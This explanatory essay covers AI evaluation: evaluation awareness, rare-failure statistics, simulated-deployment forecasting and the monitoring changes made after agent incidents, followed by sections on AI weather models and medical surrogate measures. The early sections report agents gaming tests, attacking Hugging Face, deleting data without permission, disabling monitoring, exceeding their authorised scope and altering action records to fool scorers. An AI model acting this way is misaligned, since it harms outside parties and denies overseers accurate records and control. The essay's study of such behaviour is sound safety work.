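Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, as drivers do when they see a speed camera. It may also behave worse, because it treats actions in a simulation as harmless.

OpenAI looks for a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. To detect this, OpenAI has another model read the tested model's written reasoning. On a group of alignment tests, OpenAI found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, especially on impossible coding tasks. In one experimental OpenAI training run, recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, but models in ordinary use may not show the same rise.

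The effect on a test score depends on how often a model recognises the test and how much that changes its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $r$ when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share $a$ of its tests, the measured rate is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1-a)\,r.$$

With $a = 0.206$, the test would miss about a fifth of the failures. If the true rate were 1%, the developer would measure 0.8%, which would hardly change a decision about release. With $a = 0.95$, the developer would measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. Even at 20.6%, the test could miss a large share of the failures if the model recognised mostly the tests it would otherwise fail. Graders can count recognition only when a model puts it into words, so the real share of recognised tests may be higher.

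Awareness of being tested played a different role in the July incidents. Many of the OpenAI agents knew they were in a test and attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored. Mythos 5 mistook a real situation for a test, the opposite of the mistake testers usually worry about. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Teaching a model to behave well only when it believes the stakes are real would therefore not be enough, since that belief can be wrong.

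### Failures too rare for small samples

Even a realistic test that the model doesn't recognise may be too small to find a rare failure. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A developer that sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 3,000 failures.

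| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Anthropic's six breaches, for example, occurred at a rate of one in 23,500 runs, so a sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. Anthropic would have needed to review about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. It found all six because it searched its whole archive after learning from another company's incident what to look for.

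The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start an attack on its own, and that hundreds of others would join any attack they heard about. A developer that tested 1,000 agents separately would have a 90% chance of seeing no attack. If 20,000 agents could communicate, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would start an attack, and hundreds would then join. Testing agents separately can't reveal the risk that others will join an attack, however many agents the developer tests.

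### When tests gave the right warning

Tests have also stopped a release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Nobody can know what the model would have done after release, but a list of incidents leaves out any that tests prevented, so it makes testing look less useful than it is.

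Tests built from real usage may give better warnings than prompts written to be difficult. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method in which OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow it, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. An automatic grader then counts how many of the new answers are unsafe or dishonest. Because the conversations are real, they give the model few signs that it is being tested. OpenAI found hardly any metagaming in these simulations for GPT-5.6 Sol.

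OpenAI compared forecasts from simulated deployment of GPT-5.4 with the model's behaviour after release. According to a post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, for kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts was right only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Such prompts are still useful for showing how a model behaves in extreme situations, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave. The paper itself also reports that models recognised simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones.

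Predicting how often a model will misbehave is harder than predicting whether the rate will rise or fall. OpenAI checked the simulation's accuracy by simulating GPT-5.5 on the model's own past conversations and comparing the results with its real answers. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misrepresenting finished work. If the true rate were 30 in 100,000, an error of 1.5 would give an estimate of 20 or 45. This check tested the simulation on a known model, which is easier than forecasting a new one. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

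The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much banned content overall as GPT-5.5. It predicted that banned sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that harmful answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance could explain some of these differences.

The method is hardest to use for agents, because their behaviour depends on files, programs and websites that change as they work. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. When a grader was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

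Despite this difficulty, the simulation correctly predicted that OpenAI's staff would see more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling monitoring, in coding work with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. When staff used the model, OpenAI recorded an increase similar in size to the predicted one. However, the simulation replayed individual coding sessions, so it was not designed to show what hundreds of agents would do together.

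### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 20 July and all work with the internal research model on 25 July. Its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on its staff's coding agents, and it is now extending that monitoring to training and testing. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule addresses what happened on 27 June, when staff saw an alert and decided to let the run continue.

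OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what had happened. METR also found agents experimenting on a small scale with altering the records of their actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it examined, apparently always targeting the automatic scorer and not people. Monitoring that depends on accurate records would be less reliable if agents became better at altering them.

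OpenAI also plans to run alignment tests on models it uses only internally, and to set levels of misbehaviour at which it will intervene during training. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. Before July, a model's risk to outsiders had seemed to begin with its release.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It has promised closer monitoring of test runs, stricter checks on outside companies that supply test environments, and more training against the behaviour Mythos 5 showed. It was also arranging for METR to review the incidents with access to all the records. Anthropic thinks it might have prevented the breaches simply by telling the models clearly which systems they were allowed to attack.

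## When scores carry over: weather forecasting and the theory of surrogate measures

In weather forecasting, AI models' better test scores did become better results in daily use. Weather services have long relied on physics-based models, which start from the current state of the atmosphere and calculate what follows from the laws of physics. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state tends to follow another. To test them, researchers hold back some years from the training data, give the model the state of the atmosphere on a past date and compare its forecast with what happened next. A common measure is the root mean square error,

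$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2},$$

where $f_i$ is a forecast value, such as a temperature, and $y_i$ is the value that occurred. Forecasters already used this measure to judge physics-based models, so nobody had to invent a new test for AI.

### ECMWF's AI model in service

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and co-operating states, put its own AI model, AIFS, into service on 25 February 2025. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. An ensemble version followed on 1 July. It produces 51 slightly varied forecasts to show how likely different outcomes are, and ECMWF (2025) again reported gains of up to 20%.

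The "up to" figure describes the best results. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that for forecasts several days ahead, AIFS's errors were typically 5 to 15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to an extra half a day to a day of warning. For comparison, a November 2024 upgrade of the physics-based model improved scores by several percent, its ensemble's largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011 for conditions above the surface. ECMWF is evaluating its own product, but it also built the physics-based model that AIFS outperformed.

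AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model does, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Coastal towns need accurate forecasts of both.

Test gains probably carried over because the test and the service involve the same kind of forecast and the same measures of error. The actual weather is also known within days, and no developer can influence it. ECMWF runs the two models side by side, so it can quickly see if the AI model does worse. Better forecasts needn't lead to better decisions, though, and none of these figures measure how many people left a flood zone in time.

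Even in weather forecasting, a good score didn't last without maintenance. AIFS starts from data that ECMWF's physics-based system helps produce, and an upgrade to that system changed the soil moisture values. AIFS then began predicting blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". The model had learned to infer rain from wet soil, although wet soil is mainly an effect of rain rather than a cause. ECMWF corrected the starting data and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight, which also improved its scores slightly.

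Another upgrade in 2026 changed how the physics-based system represents oceans and sea ice, and it made both versions of AIFS worse. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF retrained both versions with five months of data from the new system. This helped, but some errors in Arctic temperatures were still 30% larger than before when judged against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. The decline was less evident when judged against direct observations.

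The retrained single-forecast version also produces less blurred weather maps, but its RMSE is slightly worse. Chantry and colleagues still consider it the more useful forecast. A developer competing for first place on a leaderboard ranked by RMSE would have had a reason to keep the blurrier version.

ECMWF now runs the second version of AIFS, which adds wave forecasts. ECMWF reports that the single-forecast version predicts waves several days ahead substantially better than the physics-based model. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (December 2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The US weather agency NOAA also runs AI models operationally to supplement its physics-based ones, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. A NOAA official attributes much of their skill to training data that came mainly from the older,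 physics-based systems, so the success of AI forecasting still depends on those systems.

### Record-breaking weather

A score averaged over all days mostly reflects ordinary weather, but people need warnings most on extreme days. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) on weather outside the range of their training data. The test cases were weather in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. For 2020, the researchers found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places.

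The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all weather than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The further the weather went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data, whereas the laws of physics have no such limit.

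Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. If researchers look only at the days that reached 42°C, this ideal forecast is always 3°C too low.

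The shortfall also grows with the size of the extreme. Suppose forecasts and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. When the temperature turns out to be $d$ degrees above normal, the forecast is too low by an average of

$$d \cdot \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If the fraction is 0.1, the forecast is 1 degree too low when the weather is 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees too low when it is 15 degrees above. Errors that grow steadily with the record margin therefore do not prove that there is a cap.

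But this doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES were one random draw from the same range of outcomes, it would also fall short, on average, of weather that researchers selected for being extreme. The choice of reference data may explain part of its lead. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions of the weather. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5, the reconstruction those models were trained on, but judged HRES against its own starting data.

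In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, judging every model against the same reference. In two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models beat HRES when the reference was ERA5, but all three lost to HRES when the reference was HRES's own data. HRES forecast the strength of record winds better with either reference. Zhang and colleagues had also judged HRES and versions of two of the AI models against HRES's data, and HRES did better. The evidence that these older AI models have a real weakness is therefore strongest for wind and inconclusive for temperature.

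Newer AI ensembles can give the chance of a record directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Weather services usually correct raw forecasts statistically before using them, so the comparison includes a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble. The middle column shows how much each ensemble reduced the Brier score, which here measures the error in the predicted chance of a record.

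| Ensemble | Improvement on record heat, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | n/a | 39 to 45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9 to 16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11 to 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9 to 17% |

The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI ensembles, but it predicted records too often. Records occurred only 72% as often as it forecast, compared with about 97% for WeatherNext 2.

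These results also depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and HRES's starting data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead over the physics-based ensemble and did worse on some forecasts. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles again did better. But 50 to 52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

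Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, and found that all of them beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records from two to ten days ahead, judged against ERA5. Three also beat it on wind records, but the fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, scored 29% worse than it two days ahead. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records at two days came from cases in which no record occurred. Fewer false alarms make a warning service more useful, but they don't help it warn people about records that do occur.

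In June, Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and Engelke, two of the April study's researchers, suspected AI ensembles would have similar limits. For heat, the evidence so far is against that suspicion, though it comes from a single year and doesn't include AIFS. ECMWF points to AIFS's forecast of heavy snow on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025, an event expected about once a century. One success is weak evidence, but it shows that AI models can sometimes predict weather with no close match in their training data.

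### Surrogate measures in medicine

Few AI benchmarks measure the outcome as directly as a weather score does. Medicine has a theory of when a less direct measure can stand in for an outcome. Trials that wait for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate measure that responds sooner, such as blood pressure.

A surrogate can fail badly even if it predicts the outcome well. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. After a drug had suppressed a patient's irregular heartbeats, the trial randomly assigned the patient to either that drug or a placebo. In 1991, Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.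 Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

The drugs had improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. Irregular heartbeats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs also seem to have provoked fatal heart rhythms in some patients.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that rules out such cases. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

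$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

In other words, once we know a patient's surrogate result, we learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment they received. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. CAST's drugs did not meet this condition because they also affected the risk of death in another way.

With a simple linear model, the effect of a treatment on the outcome is

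$$\Delta T = \beta\,\Delta S + \gamma,$$

where $\beta$ is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the surrogate, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the treatment by any other route. Prentice's condition requires $\gamma = 0$.

For a benchmark, the "treatment" is replacing an old AI model with a new one. Suppose the new model scores 10 points higher, and each point normally raises the share of cases handled correctly by 0.3 percentage points, for an expected gain of 3 percentage points. If the new model also writes so confidently that staff stop checking its answers, and this lowers the share by 5 percentage points, the net result is a fall of 2 percentage points. A strong correlation between scores and outcomes among earlier models would not have revealed this, because it is evidence only about $\beta$, not $\gamma$.

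Contamination breaks the condition in a different way, because how a model was trained still matters after we know its score. If two models have the same score but one memorised the answers, we should expect that one to do worse in use. A benchmark can therefore be a sound surrogate for one way of improving a model and a bad one for another.

Prentice's condition is hard to verify because researchers need data on the outcome, which the surrogate was meant to replace, and because patients with the same surrogate result may differ in other ways. Statisticians therefore also compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. AI users could do the same with successive models. A hospital that tracked benchmark scores and patient outcomes through ten upgrades would know much more about how well the benchmark predicts those outcomes than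 one that studied a single model.

### The dispute over rankings

A score that poorly predicts a model's performance may still show which of two models is better. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends this use of benchmarks. He considers them broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

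The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that the models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also found that each extra point on the old test went with slightly more than one extra point on the new one, so the gains carried over in full to new photographs even though the old scores were too high.

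Salaudeen and Hardt went further with ImageNot, which uses web images of entirely different object categories from ImageNet's. In *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, Salaudeen reports that nine image classifier designs kept their ImageNet ranking on ImageNot. He distinguishes between evaluating a method, such as a new neural network design, and evaluating a finished model. The ImageNot result concerns methods, and Salaudeen argues that such rankings can hold even far from the intended use. Claims about how well a finished model works are much more fragile. Chatbots are finished models with different and often secret training data, so the reliability of ImageNet rankings doesn't carry over to chatbot rankings.

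Training toward a test can break the order, because developers do it to different degrees. Write a model's score as

$$s_i = a_i + b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the score its ability would earn without special preparation and $b_i$ is the bonus from training on similar tasks. If every model gets the same bonus, all the levels are too high and the ranking is right. But if model A would earn 70 points and gets a bonus of 2, while model B would earn 66 and gets a bonus of 8, B wins by 74 to 72. No one has to cheat for this to happen, since training on a kind of task is a normal way to improve a model.

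Hardt himself helped document this problem in a 2025 paper with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner, which Koyejo cites. One remedy, which Hardt has also studied, is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it. This makes the bonuses more equal, but outsiders often lack the necessary access to the models. The results also don't show what most buyers want to know, which is how well the model performs as sold.

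Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks the two sides are mostly arguing about different uses of benchmarks. He compares a benchmark to a compass if it only has to rank models, and to a certificate if it has to show that a system is ready for use. A researcher who follows a bad compass may waste a training run, but if a regulator relies on a bad certificate, the harm falls on people who had no part in the test. A company can also try a model on a small scale before committing to it, which is often harder for a regulator.

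This distinction settles much of the dispute, but even for a buyer, a correct order isn't always enough. For example, the AI grader for the Remote Labor Index got the order roughly right but passed far too many projects. The weather studies also show that the order of two forecasts can depend on the reference data, even when nobody has trained toward the test.

### Checking a score

Anyone who wants to rely on a benchmark gain can check whether it carries over. Suppose a bank is considering a new AI model to answer customers' emails because it scores 10 points higher than the old one on a public benchmark.

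1. State the outcome. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a claim concerns something directly measurable or an abstract quality. "Understands customers" is abstract. The bank could instead count the customers whose problem is solved without a second email within two weeks.

2. Predict the result in advance. The bank might write down that it expects at least 3 points more solved problems and will keep the old model if the gain is below 1. Otherwise it could search the results afterwards for whichever measure happened to improve.

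3. Measure the outcome on a sample of real use. The bank randomly sends some emails to each model, with staff ready to correct serious mistakes. It should also record complaints and wrong advice, because a new model can do harm in ways the main measure misses. Where real use would be too dangerous, as with tests of biological weapons skills, a realistic substitute has to do, and the conclusion is weaker.

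4. Estimate the pass-through. If each model answers 5,000 emails and the share of solved problems rises from 60% to 64%, the pass-through is 4 points out of 10, or 40%. The 95% interval for the gain is about 2 to 6 points, so the pass-through could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. With only 500 emails per model, the interval would run from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10, and the bank would have learned very little.

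5. Repeat the check when the model changes, and also when its inputs or users do. AIFS produced false rain after a change in its starting data, although the model itself was the same. For the bank, a new type of account or a redesigned contact form could have a similar effect. Keeping the old model on a small random share of emails would let it compare the two continuously, much as ECMWF does by running its physics-based model alongside AIFS.
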